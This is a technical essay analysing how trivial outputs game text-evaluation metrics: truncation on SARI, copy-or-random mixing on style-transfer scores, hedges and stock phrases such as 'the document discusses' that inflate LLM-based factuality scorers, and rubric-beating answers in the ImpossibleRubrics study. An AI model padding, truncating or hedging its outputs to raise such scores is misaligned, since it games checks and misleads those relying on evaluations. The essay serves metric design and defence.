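The programs' score of 0 on the hard stratum is also weaker evidence against substitution than it seems. The 168 implicit units in the main corpus come from a fixed set of phrases, so a program that had this set could swap each phrase for one that suits the new value. If it got every implicit unit right, it would score 168/461, or 0.36, on the hard stratum, well above the weakest language model's 0.148. Kruthof's claim that substitution from a list cannot succeed on the hard stratum is therefore too strong for the main corpus.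 The stress-test corpus supports the claim better, because each implicit sentence there has its own wording.

### How far the language models exceed the floor

Kruthof tested four language models on the stress-test corpus under three protocols. In direct edit, the model returns the full revised manuscript. In patch edit, it returns only the sentences it rewrote. In plan-then-edit, it writes a short plan before the full revision.

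| Model | Protocol | ERA | Lead over Find-Replace, in points | Share of the remaining 0.25 gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Direct edit | 0.904 | 15.4 | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Direct edit | 0.867 | 11.7 | 47% |
| Qwen3 235B | Plan-then-edit | 0.827 | 7.7 | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Patch edit | 0.773 | 2.2 | 9% |

The last column divides each lead by 0.25, the amount by which Find-Replace falls short of a perfect score. If the models handle the easy units as well as the program does, this estimates the share of the other units they get right. By that estimate, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved fewer than one in ten, although its ERA of 0.773 looks respectable. Its lead is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 3.3 points. But it was the only model in this comparison to use the patch protocol, so the result could be due to the model or the protocol.

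On the hard stratum of the main corpus, the best system, Claude Opus 4.7 with a direct edit, leads the two programs by 70.5 points (interval 63.3 to 77.5). Kruthof calls this gap a sanity check on the floor, not an estimate of how much better models are than programs. The hard stratum is more useful for comparing language models and seeing how many difficult updates they miss.

The mixed corpus has its own limitation, which is that the lead depends on how many easy units it contains. Let e be the share of easy units, E a system's ERA on them and H its ERA on the rest. Then

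ERA = e · E + (1 − e) · H

A perfect substitution program has E = 1 and H = 0, so it scores e. A model with E = 1 and H = 0.7 scores higher by 0.7(1 − e), which is 17.5 points when e is 0.75 but only 7 points when e is 0.9, even though the model is equally capable in both cases. Kruthof's generator determines e, and its value in real papers is unknown. An audit of 199 recent papers on benchmarks and datasets found that 37.2% contained qualitative claims that depend on a number, but this doesn't show how many of the sentences affected by an edit would be hard.

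The verdicts on Claude Opus 4.7's edits of the main corpus show how much the easy units can hide. Kruthof ran the model with and without a plan:

| Type of required update | Units | Correct, direct edit | Correct, plan-then-edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number mention | 1,239 | 1,239 | 1,232 |
| Literal qualifier | 226 | 225 | 222 |
| Implicit | 168 | 122 | 101 |
| Free-form | 274 | 192 | 141 |
| All | 1,907 | 1,778 (93%) | 1,696 (89%) |

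With planning, the model made 72 fewer of the 442 implicit and free-form updates, a drop of 16 points. Over all units the drop is only 4 points, which a reader could easily dismiss. Kruthof suggests several possible causes but doesn't test them. One is that the plan leaves out some sentences that need updating, in which case planning would turn a nearly complete edit into a partial one.

### Mixing two bad strategies

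A system can also do one part of the job on some items and another part on the rest. Researchers found this exploit in style transfer, the task of rewriting a sentence in another style, such as formal English or Shakespeare's, without changing its meaning. Researchers usually score outputs separately on style, fluency and how well they keep the meaning.

In *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020) built a baseline that copies the input with probability p, which preserves the meaning but leaves the style unchanged. Otherwise, it returns a random sentence from a collection in the target style, so the style is right but the meaning is unrelated. They tuned p on validation data, choosing 0.4 for formality and 0.5 for Shakespeare.

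They measured style accuracy (ACC) as the share of outputs that a classifier assigns to the target style, and fluency (FL) as the share that another classifier accepts as grammatical. Similarity (SIM) compares the meaning of the output with that of a reference. One way to combine the three is to average each over the test set and take the geometric mean of the averages. Krishna and colleagues proposed multiplying the scores within each sentence before averaging:

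J = (1/N) Σ ACC(x) · SIM(x) · FL(x)

where N is the number of sentences. Within a sentence, ACC and FL are either 0 or 1, so an output in the wrong style or with bad grammar scores 0.

A two-sentence test set shows why the order matters. System A copies one sentence and returns a random sentence for the other. System B rewrites one sentence perfectly and gets both style and meaning wrong in the other.

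| Output | Style | Meaning | Fluency | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sentence 1 (copied) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A, sentence 2 (random) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, sentence 1 (perfect) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, sentence 2 (failed) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both systems average 0.5 for style, 0.5 for meaning and 1 for fluency, so both have a geometric mean of 0.63. Averaging first discards information about which scores belong to the same sentence. Multiplying each sentence's scores before averaging correctly gives System A 0 and System B 0.5.

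Krishna and colleagues' results on formality show the same effect. They compared the baseline with UNMT, which adapts machine translation methods, and DLSM, then the leading system. The geometric mean includes a cube root and J does not, so the table also gives the plain product of the three averages, which is on the same scale as J.

| Output | ACC | SIM | FL | Geometric mean of averages | Product of averages | J |
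|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied input | 5.2 | 80.1 | 88.4 | 33.3 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Copy-or-random baseline | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 | 20.4 | 7.3 |
| UNMT | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| DLSM | 78.0 | 47.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 20.0 | 18.6 |
| Human reference | 93.3 | 100 | 89.7 | 94.2 | 83.7 | 83.8 |

The baseline's geometric mean is slightly higher than those of both real systems. Multiplying the scores within each sentence instead, which gives J, barely lowers UNMT's score, from 20.2 to 20.0, but lowers the baseline's from 20.4 to 7.3. The baseline rarely scores well on both style and meaning in the same sentence. On the Shakespeare data, its geometric mean of 51.6 is above UNMT's 50.8 but below DLSM's 53.5, and its J of 4.1 is far below that of either system.

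The baseline also scores higher than either of the strategies it mixes. Its geometric mean is 58.9, compared with 33.3 for copying alone and about 46 for random sentences alone. The last figure is an estimate from the baseline's averages, which imply that random sentences would have an ACC of about 95, a SIM of 11 and an FL of 90. Mixing cannot raise J in this way, because J is an average over sentences and a mixture must on average score between its two ingredients, here 4.2 for copying and about 9.4 for random sentences. Designers can check any combined score for this exploit by testing whether a mixture of two trivial outputs scores clearly higher than both.

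UNMT and DLSM nearly tied with the baseline partly because they were weak systems. Human raters accepted fewer than a quarter of their formality outputs as paraphrases of the input. Krishna and colleagues' own system, STRAP, beat the baseline by a wide margin on both scores, with a geometric mean of 76.3 and a J of 45.5. The flawed order probably had a limited effect on published rankings, because only 5 of the 23 papers they surveyed combined the three scores.

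Multiplying first doesn't stop every exploit of this kind. In *Style Transfer for Texts*, Tikhonov, Shibaev and colleagues (2019) had already shown another on restaurant and shop reviews, where the task was to turn negative reviews into positive ones and the reverse. They replaced each output that a classifier placed in the wrong style with a copy of another output in the right style, choosing the one with the highest BLEU against the input. This raised accuracy to 100% and also raised BLEU against human rewrites, while BLEU against the input stayed within its normal variation between training runs.

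This replacement would also raise J. An output in the wrong style scores 0, so a fluent duplicate in the right style scores higher as long as its similarity to the reference is above 0. Random sentences had a similarity of about 11 out of 100 on the formality data, which explains why they score higher on J than copies do. Giving 0 to outputs below a minimum similarity would remove most of this credit, but it could also penalise good rewrites that use very different words.

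The order of calculation also matters for EditPropBench's CCG, because of its gate. Suppose an editor makes only the direct edit on half of the items and leaves the others unchanged, and GCS is 0 throughout. If the scorer computes CCG for each item and then averages, the result is about 0.5. If it averages LES first, LES is 0.5 and CCG is only 0.009, so the inconsistent manuscripts barely affect the score. Kruthof defines the metrics for a single revision, which suggests that the scorer computes CCG for each item first, the safer order.

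### Current practice in style transfer

The copy-or-random result dates from 2020, and some evaluations now routinely multiply scores within each sentence. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which systems rewrite toxic sentences politely in 15 languages. The organisers multiply each sentence's scores for toxicity, similarity and fluency, then average the products. The toxicity score is 0 if the output is more toxic than the input, and 1 if it is less toxic than a human rewrite.

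The organisers also run two trivial systems. "Duplicate" copies the input, and "Delete" removes any word on a list of obscenities (3,390 entries for English and 141,000 for Russian). Like Find-Replace, Delete handles the explicit cases but leaves an insult made of ordinary words untouched. For a second ranking, the organisers trained a language model to judge toxicity and similarity. They did not use one for fluency because every model they tried correlated below 0.35 with human ratings.

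*Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (2025), which changes the style of a language model's answers, still follows the older order of averaging before combining. It multiplies overall style accuracy by mean similarity and mean fluency. *HyperStyler* (2026), on imitating an author's style, reports a geometric mean of human ratings for style and content. Its score of 0.46 appears to come from combining the ratings for each item first, because the geometric mean of the two averages would be higher, at about 0.59 if the content ratings run from 0 to 2.

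Similarity scores can favour partial edits, because a rewrite that changes the style only slightly stays close to the original wording and scores well even if it gets a fact wrong. *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) tested this with 500 rewrites. For each source sentence, one rewrite changed the style heavily and kept the content, and another changed the style less but introduced an error. BLEU against the source correlated at −0.17 with human ratings of content preservation, compared with an average of 0.57 on the outputs of real systems in earlier datasets. Llama 3 70B, a language model given the source, the rewrite and the intended style, reached 0.82 on the new set. Pauli and colleagues designed the pairs to separate style from content, and GPT-4o mini generated 400 of the 500 rewrites, so the results show that BLEU can fail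 badly but don't measure how often it does.

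## Truncation: deleting part of the text

An editor can also avoid a difficult passage by deleting it. A truncation probe tests whether a metric rewards this. It copies the beginning of the text and drops the rest, without regard to meaning. A sentence that breaks off is worse than an intact one, so the probe should normally score below the unchanged copy, but on SARI it nearly always scores higher.

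### How SARI credits a blind cut

SARI is the mean of F_add, F_keep and P_del, the scores for the n-grams that the output added, kept and deleted. Each score is an average over n-gram lengths from 1 to 4.

For example, the ten-word original is "Officials approved this new budget after a very long debate", and the reference drops only the word "very". Cutting the last fifth of the original leaves "Officials approved this new budget after a very".

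The copy keeps all ten words, and the reference kept nine of them. Its precision on single words is therefore 9/10 and its recall 9/9, which gives an F1 of 0.947. The cut text keeps eight words, seven of them correctly, so precision is 7/8, recall is 7/9 and F1 is 0.824. The other lengths work the same way, and the last column gives the share of removed n-grams that the reference also dropped:

| n-gram length | Keep, copied | Keep, last fifth cut | Delete, last fifth cut |
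|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.947 | 0.824 | 0 of 2 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.857 | 1 of 2 |
| 3 | 0.769 | 0.909 | 2 of 2 |
| 4 | 0.727 | 0.889 | 2 of 2 |
| Average | 0.830 | 0.870 | 0.625 |

Neither output adds anything, so both have an add score of 0, and the copy also has a delete score of 0. On a 100-point scale, the copy scores 83.0/3 = 27.7 and the cut text scores (87.0 + 62.5)/3 = 49.8.

The cut text wrongly removed "long" and "debate", which the reference kept, and left "very", the only word the reference dropped. It still earns delete credit because SARI also counts longer n-grams. The sequence "very long debate" is missing from the reference because the human editor removed "very", and from the cut text because the sentence stops too early, but SARI counts this as agreement. The keep score also rises because the cut removes sequences such as "a very long", which count against the copy. An output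 identical to the reference still scores far higher, at 91.7.

A blind cut should earn some of this credit on almost any sentence. Suppose a human editor keeps each word with probability 0.8, independently of the others. A single word disappears 20% of the time, but a four-word sequence survives only if all four words do, so it disappears 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of the time. Averaged over lengths of one to four words, a randomly chosen deletion is right 41% of the time, which adds 13.7 points to SARI. The true figure is probably lower because real editors tend to change neighbouring words together. The cut also loses some keep credit.

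Credit for deletion is especially easy to earn when only precision counts. Choshen and Abend point out that an output that removes just one word gets a perfect delete score if every reference also removed that word. *EASSE*, a software package for evaluating simplification (Alva-Manchego, Martin and colleagues, 2019), uses F1 for deletion instead, so an output also loses credit for keeping words it should have deleted. This lowers the cut sentence's score only from 49.8 to 46.5.

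### The effect of dividing by zero

Whether truncation scores higher than copying can depend on which program calculates SARI. A copy deletes nothing, so its delete precision is 0/0. Xu's original Python code, *SARI*, sets this to 0. Hugging Face's version sets it to 1 so that an output identical to the reference gets full marks, but this also gives full delete credit to any output that deletes nothing.

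| Program | Copied sentence | Last fifth cut |
|---|---|---|
| Xu's original code | 27.7 | 49.8 |
| EASSE | 27.7 | 46.5 |
| Hugging Face | 69.3 | 58.2 |

On this sentence, Hugging Face's convention ranks the copy above the cut text only because it gives the copy credit for deletions it never made. The user annadmitrieva reported the same effect in *Differences between this metric and SARI from the EASSE library*, where another copied sentence scored 21.87 in EASSE and 55.21 in the Hugging Face version. The gap of 33.33 points is the value of a full delete score.

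An unchanged copy of ASSET's test sentences scores 20.73 in EASSE. By the same arithmetic, it would score about 54 with Hugging Face's code, which is higher than the 44.87 that human simplifications get in EASSE. A SARI score therefore means little unless the paper names the program used or reports that program's score for an unchanged copy.

### Truncation on 27 datasets

*MUSS* (2020) used truncation as a baseline, keeping the first 80% of each sentence, and described it as strong. On TurkCorpus, truncation scored 33.10, compared with 26.29 for copying and 33.09 for BTRLTS, a system trained without paired examples. In French, truncation scored 33.44. A much more elaborate baseline, which translated the French into English, simplified it with the best English model and translated it back, scored 33.48.

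The largest comparison is by Ryan, Naous and Xu (2023), in *Revisiting non-English Text Simplification*. Their benchmark, MultiSim, combines 27 datasets in 12 languages. For each dataset, they used EASSE to score the unchanged source text and the same text without its last 20% of words. They also trained mT5, a multilingual language model with 580 million parameters, on up to three sets of data: the dataset's own training data, all the data in the same language, and all the data in every language.

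| Dataset | Copied | Last 20% cut | mT5, one dataset | mT5, one language | mT5, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET (English) | 20.73 | 29.66 | 35.98 | 42.77 | 41.56 |
| Newsela (Spanish) | 24.21 | 31.64 | 29.89 | 28.56 | 35.36 |
| CBST (Basque) | 23.46 | 32.58 | – | – | 32.83 |
| Simpitiki (Italian) | 32.45 | 32.00 | – | 20.10 | 24.27 |

Truncating the input scored higher than copying it unchanged on 25 of the 27 datasets. On the Spanish Newsela data, truncation also beat two of the three trained models. In Basque, it came within 0.25 points of the trained model, mT5, which is too small a difference to be meaningful on a test set of 46 sentences. The SARI score of 32.83 for mT5 is therefore no evidence that the model learned to simplify Basque.

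The exceptions are Simpitiki and a Japanese dataset, EasyJA. Simpitiki's simplifications barely differ from the originals (an unchanged copy scores 95.23 BLEU), so the references keep nearly all the text that truncation removes. Copying also beats both trained models on Simpitiki, perhaps because the models edit too much.

The Japanese results look unreliable. On the second Japanese dataset, EasyJAExt, the cut text has a SARI of 35.32 and a BLEU of 0.00. Removing a fifth of a sentence should not eliminate every match with the reference. Japanese does not put spaces between words, so the program may have cut far more than a fifth.

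BLEU ranks the copy above the truncated text on all 27 datasets. Because SARI penalises copying and BLEU penalises truncation, a designer who tested only one of these outputs could wrongly conclude that one of the metrics was safe. Adding a readability formula would not help. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level uses sentence and word length to estimate the years of schooling a reader needs, and *MUSS* reports that truncation lowers it from 10.0 to 7.9 on TurkCorpus. The human simplifications have a grade level of 8.8, so the formula rates them as harder to read than the truncated sentences.

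Ryan and colleagues had volunteers rate human and model outputs but not the truncated sentences, so nobody has measured how bad those sentences are. Some may be acceptable, since a sentence can end in a detail that a good editor would drop. But a rule that always cuts the same share of a sentence does so whether the ending is such a detail or the main point.

Reporting SARI's three components separately makes the problem visible. *GRS* (2022) does this for the English Newsela data:

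| Output | SARI | Add | Delete | Keep | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 12.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 36.72 | 23.0 |
| Kumar and colleagues' system (2020) | 38.36 | 1.01 | 77.58 | 36.51 | 9.6 |
| Martin and colleagues' system (2020) | 38.29 | 4.44 | 76.02 | 34.42 | 12.5 |

Kumar and colleagues' system has almost the same keep score as the copy and adds almost nothing. About 99% of its 26-point lead over the copy comes from deletion. Newsela's professional editors also cut heavily, and the system may have cut the right words, so this doesn't make it a bad system. But the two systems tie on SARI even though one earns four times as much credit for new wording. The add score is the only part of SARI that can never reward truncation.

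### SARI in 2025 and 2026

SARI is still the main metric for simplification. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) used it as the primary automatic measure in a competition on rewriting medical abstracts for the public. *Simplify-This* (2026) describes it as the de facto standard, and *SimpCue* (2026) treats it as the primary metric for simplification in several languages. In October 2026, *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* still called it the standard metric. The system in that paper writes several versions of a text and chooses one using a rule that approximates SARI's keep and delete components. A truncated sentence scores well on both, so such a rule needs a separate check that the sentence is complete.

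Papers that report SARI do not seem to include a truncation baseline regularly. *Simplify-This* adds a check for copied input, and *SimpCue* adds BLEU, BERTScore and a character-level overlap score. *Evaluating Small Decoder-Only Language Models for Grammar Correction and Text Simplification* (Lamelas, 2026) reports how much each model shortened or lengthened the text. Gemma 2B, a small language model, scored about 55 on ASSET, only four points below GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the length figures show that its outputs were often much longer than the originals. Both scores are far above EASSE's 44.87 for human simplifications, which suggests that the paper used a different version of SARI. If that version sets 0/0 to 1, Gemma barely outscored an unchanged copy of the input.

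A truncation baseline would also help interpret improvements from training. In *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026), training raised a model's SARI on a Catalan version of ASSET from 47.75 to 50.42 and also stopped the model from writing too much. Shorter output may account for part of the gain. Cutting the original model's outputs to the same length and rescoring them would show how much.

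*Translate or Simplify First* (2026) interprets a low SARI as a sign that a system left too much of the source unchanged, and its manual error count supports this. Inferring quality from a high SARI is less safe, because a high score shows that a system changed the text but not that the changes were good. *THM@SimpleText 2025* (2025) raises similar doubts. Its sentences that had become more complex stayed closer to the originals than its rephrased ones did, which could have raised their SARI. The paper treats this as a possible sign of problems with the evaluation measures.

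### Missing sentences in a whole document

EditPropBench's truncation probe, Truncation-Abuse, returns only an early portion of the manuscript. Kruthof does not say how large the portion is. An editor can gain by leaving out difficult sentences if the scorer excludes missing sentences from the calculation instead of counting them as wrong.

Consider an item with 16 required updates, of which 12 are easy and 4 belong to the hard stratum, with half of them in each half of the document:

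| Output | ERA if missing units count as wrong | ERA if missing units are left out |
|---|---|---|
| Updates the 12 easy units, leaves the 4 hard ones unchanged | 12/16 = 0.75 | 12/16 = 0.75 |
| Updates the 12 easy units, deletes the 4 hard ones | 12/16 = 0.75 | 12/12 = 1 |
| Updates 6 units in the first half, drops the second half | 6/16 = 0.375 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Copies the first half, drops the second half | 0/16 = 0 | 0/8 = 0 |
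| Empty document | 0/16 = 0 | 0/0, undefined |

If the scorer excludes missing units, an editor can get a perfect ERA by deleting every sentence it can't fix. EditPropBench avoids this on its headline metric by sending missing sentences to the judge, which should score them 0 because no text states the new value.

A truncated copy with no edits has an ERA of 0 under both rules, so it cannot show which rule a scorer follows. A better test would make all the easy substitutions and then delete the hard sentences. The correct score for that output on this item is 0.75, so a score of 1 would reveal the fault.

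The same choice affects the other metrics. If a missing protected sentence does not count as damage, deleting half of the document has no effect on CDR. Deletion improves consistency even more easily, because it removes stale sentences that contradict the new value. Suppose an editor corrects the direct target and deletes every sentence that depends on it. If GCS considers only the remaining sentences, LES and GCS are both 1 and CCG is 0, the same as for a perfect revision. Truncation-Abuse passed on Kruthof's two smaller corpora but was indeterminate on the main one, so the result there does not rule out this exploit.

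### When deletion is the right edit

A metric that counts every missing sentence as an error penalizes justified deletions. Suppose an author writes that a corpus is too large to check by hand, and an edit then reduces the corpus to 80 documents. The best revision may be to remove the sentence about its size.

In EditPropBench's hard stratum, Claude Opus 4.7 got no credit for 17 correct removals among the 19 deletion units. Kruthof says that crediting them would raise the model's ERA from 0.705 to 0.744. The matcher accepted 30 of the model's hard units and the judge accepted another 295, for a total of 325 out of 461. Adding the 17 removals gives 342/461 = 0.742, and 0.744 would need one more success.

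A larger discrepancy is that the count of 17 deletion units without credit conflicts with Kruthof's breakdown by sentence type. In that breakdown, the same model gets 314 of the 442 implicit and free-form units right, so the other 11 of its 325 successes must be deletion units. But if 17 of the 19 deletion units got no credit, at most 2 could be successes. The two sets of counts can't both describe the same scoring run, so the size of the correction is uncertain until someone recounts the individual verdicts.

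If absence alone earned credit, an empty document would get an ERA of 0.041. That is just below 0.05, the smallest difference in ERA that Kruthof treats as important, so a bound of 0.05 on the null probe's ERA would allow this score. The score would rise with the share of deletion units, reaching 0.2 on a benchmark where a fifth of the updates were deletions.

Some further condition has to separate a deliberate deletion from an omission. Three conditions use information that the benchmark already has. The scorer could give credit only if the sentences on both sides of the deleted one survive, only if the direct edit is correct, or only if nearly all the protected sentences survive, say 95%. The table shows which outputs would get credit for one deletion unit in the second half of a manuscript:

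| Output | No condition | Both neighbours survive | Direct edit correct | 95% of protected sentences survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty document | Yes | No | No | No |
| Direct edit made, second half dropped | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Direct edit made, every hard sentence deleted | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Correct revision | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |

Requiring a correct direct edit is too weak, because an editor can make that edit and then leave out the rest of the text. Requiring both neighbouring sentences to survive rejects large cuts, but it also penalises a good editor who removes two adjacent sentences, and it needs an exception for the first and last sentences of the document. Requiring protected sentences to survive seems the best single condition, because it rejects both kinds of bulk deletion and does not depend on where the deleted sentence stood.

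None of the three rejects an editor that deletes every hard sentence and leaves the rest alone. ERA limits how much this editor gains, since it gets 19 units right and 442 wrong. A separate deletion score would describe its behaviour better. The editor makes all 19 required deletions, so its recall is perfect, but its precision is only 19/461, or 4%.

Another solution is to require the editor to mark its deletions. Under the patch protocol, the model returns each rewritten sentence with an identifier, so it could delete a sentence by returning its identifier with a deletion mark. Running out of space or skipping a passage would then never be mistaken for a deletion. However, the instructions would have to mention deletion as an option, a hint the model doesn't get when it returns a full manuscript.

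An editor of a full manuscript may also merge two sentences into one. The second sentence is then no longer separate, but its content is still there and may be correct, so the scorer would have to search the neighbouring text for the new value before calling the sentence absent. A designer can test the chosen rule with a positive control, a revision that includes some merged sentences and all the correct deletions. This revision should have an ERA of 1. A second version that also lacks all the remaining hard sentences should score no more than 19/461 on the hard stratum.

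## Hedging and padding: adding words without making the change

An editor that cannot work out a correction can add words instead. A hedge is a cautious or vague clause, such as "though the exact size may vary". Padding is any added text that contributes nothing. Neither corrects a false sentence, so a text that is otherwise unchanged deserves no credit.

Either stage of EditPropBench's scorer could give credit by mistake. A string matcher checks that the new value appears, not that the sentence asserts it, so a passing mention may be enough. Similarly, τ-bench passed an agent that printed all its data. An LLM judge may accept a vague phrase such as "across a number of documents", which fits both 80 and 215 documents, because it does not contradict the new value.

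Kruthof reports that two variants of the benchmark's hedge probe, Hedge-Bot v2 and v3, passed on all three corpora. The paper does not give the wording of the hedging clauses or explain how the variants differ. This matters because the scorer's rules treat some hedges very differently from others.

### Tracing a hedge through the scorer

The matcher requires the new value and rejects the old one unless the sentence marks it as revised. The table applies these rules to some invented edits of the item in which the corpus shrinks from 215 documents to 80:

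| Sentence after the edit | New value present | Old value present | Matcher | Deserved credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "across 215 paper-like documents, though the exact count may vary" | No | Yes | Rejects | 0 |
| "across 215 paper-like documents, or perhaps nearer 80" | Yes | Yes | Rejects | 0 |
| "across 80 paper-like documents, reduced from 215" | Yes | Yes, as a marked revision | Credits | 1 |
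| "across 215 paper-like documents, revised from 80" | Yes | Yes | Depends on the exception | 0 |
| "a benchmark neither tiny nor sprawling, though sizes are relative" | No | No | Rejects | 0 |
| "a benchmark neither tiny nor sprawling, which some might call small-scale" | Yes | No | Credits | 0 |

The matcher handles the plain hedges on number mentions well because 215 is still in the sentence. "Revised from 80" reverses the two values. If the exception only looks for a word like "revised", it would let this sentence through, so it should also check which value the sentence presents as current.

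The "small-scale" hedge is a bigger problem. The old value, "medium-scale", never occurred in "neither tiny nor sprawling", so the sentence already passes the check for the old value. Adding "small-scale" anywhere in it then meets both conditions, and the sentence never reaches the judge, which receives only the matcher's rejections. If this worked on all 274 free-form units, a program that appended such a clause would have an ERA of 274/461, or 0.59, on the hard stratum, where the language models range from 0.148 to 0.705. The program could add the clause to every sentence without identifying which ones depend on the edit, although that would damage the protected sentences and raise CDR.

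This estimate assumes that the matcher does not recognise free-form phrases as versions of the old value. Hedge-Bot's pass cannot confirm this, because Hedge-Bot's clauses may never mention the new value. Also sending the matcher's acceptances on the hard stratum to the judge would close this gap with little extra work, since there were only 30 for Claude Opus 4.7's direct edits.

Whether a hedged sentence that reaches the judge gets credit depends largely on the question the judge answers. Kruthof's judge decides whether the sentence asserts the new value, which "across a number of documents" does not. A judge that looked only for contradictions would accept it. Kruthof's judge made no crediting errors on 20 held-out test cases for required updates, but with so few cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 14% (a one-sided 95% bound). If it credited hedged sentences at that rate,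 a manuscript full of hedges would score almost as well on the hard stratum as the weakest language model. Hedge-Bot's results on the full corpora are therefore better evidence than the 20 cases, at least for the clauses Hedge-Bot used.

### Stock phrases that raise factuality scores

Outside editing, a study of summarization metrics gives direct evidence that empty phrases can raise a metric's score. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six metrics that score how well a summary agrees with its source document. To find phrases that might raise scores, they looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the top-scoring fifth of summaries on each metric, which led them to the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence claiming that the summary agrees with its source, with slight variations between metrics: "The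 summary entails the information the document discusses."

They scored each phrase in place of the summary and then at the end of it. The phrases alone scored over 0.2 higher than the real summaries on four metrics: SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Adding them to the summaries raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a summary's factual errors did, and often more than replacing a small summarising model with a much stronger one.

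Ramprasad and Wallace give a striking example for each metric, which suggests how the exploit may work:

| Metric | Summary alone | Phrase alone | Summary with phrase | Average of summary and phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

For UniEval and MiniCheck, the combined score equals the average of the two separate scores, as it would if each metric scored every sentence and averaged the results. If they do work this way, padding dilutes any error, and five copies of the phrase would raise MiniCheck's score from 0.005 to about 0.82. Taking the lowest sentence score instead would prevent this, but one misjudged sentence could then give a good long summary a low score. Padding does not dilute errors in ERA because the benchmark fixes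 the list of units in advance, so extra sentences do not count.

MiniCheck's example uses the fragment "the document discusses", but the phrases in the other three examples assert that the summary is accurate, which is the opposite of hedging. Ramprasad and Wallace tried a real hedge: "This summary reflects one possible understanding, though interpretations may differ." They conclude that qualifiers like this can also raise scores on most of the specialised metrics.

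The added phrases did not inflate scores from QuestEval, which compares answers to questions about the two texts. But its scores also did not improve meaningfully when people corrected a summary's errors, so it fails the positive control.

The sixth metric, a prompt asking the general-purpose language model GPT-4o mini to score the summary's consistency with the source, passed both tests. Its scores hardly moved when the phrases were added and rose when the errors were corrected. Ramprasad and Wallace did not test why. One plausible reason is that the model answers a single question about the whole summary, so a stock phrase doesn't get a separate high score that could raise the summary's score. Another is that the model had no special training on scored summaries, which might have taught it to associate certain phrases with accuracy.

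The judge has a different weakness because it relies partly on prior knowledge. It scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases when the source agreed with the facts, and in 3.1% when the source contradicted them. EditPropBench largely avoids this problem because its manuscripts describe invented benchmarks, about which the judge has no prior knowledge.

*Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) also found that an LLM-based scoring system resisted padding. Meaningless extra text did not raise its scores, and certain formulaic phrases raised them by only 0.16 standard deviations. The paper attributes this rise to new information in the phrases. If so, some of it may have been deserved.

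### A total that hides a weak component

Combining several metrics can reduce how much padding raises the overall score, but it can also hide which component is vulnerable to padding. *Matter to Mechanism* (Sourav, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,645 materials science problems, mostly about batteries. A system reads a problem and proposes a solution, and formulas score the proposal on six qualities, each from 0 to 1. Alignment with the problem makes up 20% of the total score, mechanistic specificity 18% and plausibility 15%.

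They tested the formulas with 75 examples of each of three kinds of empty writing. Jargon stuffing adds technical terms, problem mirroring repeats the wording of the problem, and verbose fake reasoning adds steps that explain nothing. The table shows the average change from the original outputs:

| Writing style | Alignment | Specificity | Plausibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon stuffing | +0.068 | −0.131 | −0.158 | −0.035 |
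| Problem mirroring | +0.133 | −0.130 | −0.089 | −0.035 |
| Verbose fake reasoning | +0.060 | −0.149 | −0.131 | −0.054 |

Sourav and colleagues conclude that the total is harder to exploit than its components. That is true of these examples, but they did more than add words. Verbose reasoning lowered specificity by 0.149, so the originals must have averaged at least 0.149. Only the solutions taken from published papers (0.207) and those of ChemDFM-8B, a chemistry model (0.171), have averages that high. The test therefore seems to have replaced unusually specific proposals with vague ones, which should lower the total whether or not the metric rewards padding.

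A cleaner test would keep the whole proposal and add the problem's wording to it. If alignment rose by the same 0.133 and nothing else changed, the total would rise by 0.20 × 0.133, or about 0.027. The five systems ranked below ChemDFM-8B have totals between 0.379 and 0.388, so the rise would be about three times the gap between the best and worst of them.

The alignment component also fails a positive control. Solutions from published papers average 0.110 on it, lower than every AI system's average. Sourav and colleagues explain that these solutions are narrower and less likely to repeat the problem's wording. The component is probably measuring shared vocabulary more than relevance, since its scores are lowest for published solutions and rise most when a text copies the question.

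### When a hedge is the right answer

Telling the judge to penalise hedging can create a new exploit. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies rubrics, the lists of criteria that a judge uses to award points. It has 169 tasks in which a question demands a firm conclusion that the supplied evidence cannot support, so an honest answer has to say that the evidence is insufficient.

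One task asks for a single percentage, without hedging, for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence reports no trials on preventing infection and gives no such probability. A language model wrote a rubric that gave 15 of its 100 points for avoiding hedges and 20 for answering "0.0%" on prevention, treating the lack of trials as evidence of no effect. An answer that confidently stated 0.0% scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

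For each task, a certificate lists what an honest answer must and must not claim. Qin and colleagues had one language model, Claude Opus 5, write an answer meant to beat the rubric and another, Claude Haiku 4.5, score it alongside an honest answer. Opus 5 then checked the attacking answer against the certificate. They counted the rubric as exploited if the attacking answer violated the certificate and still scored at least as high as the honest one.

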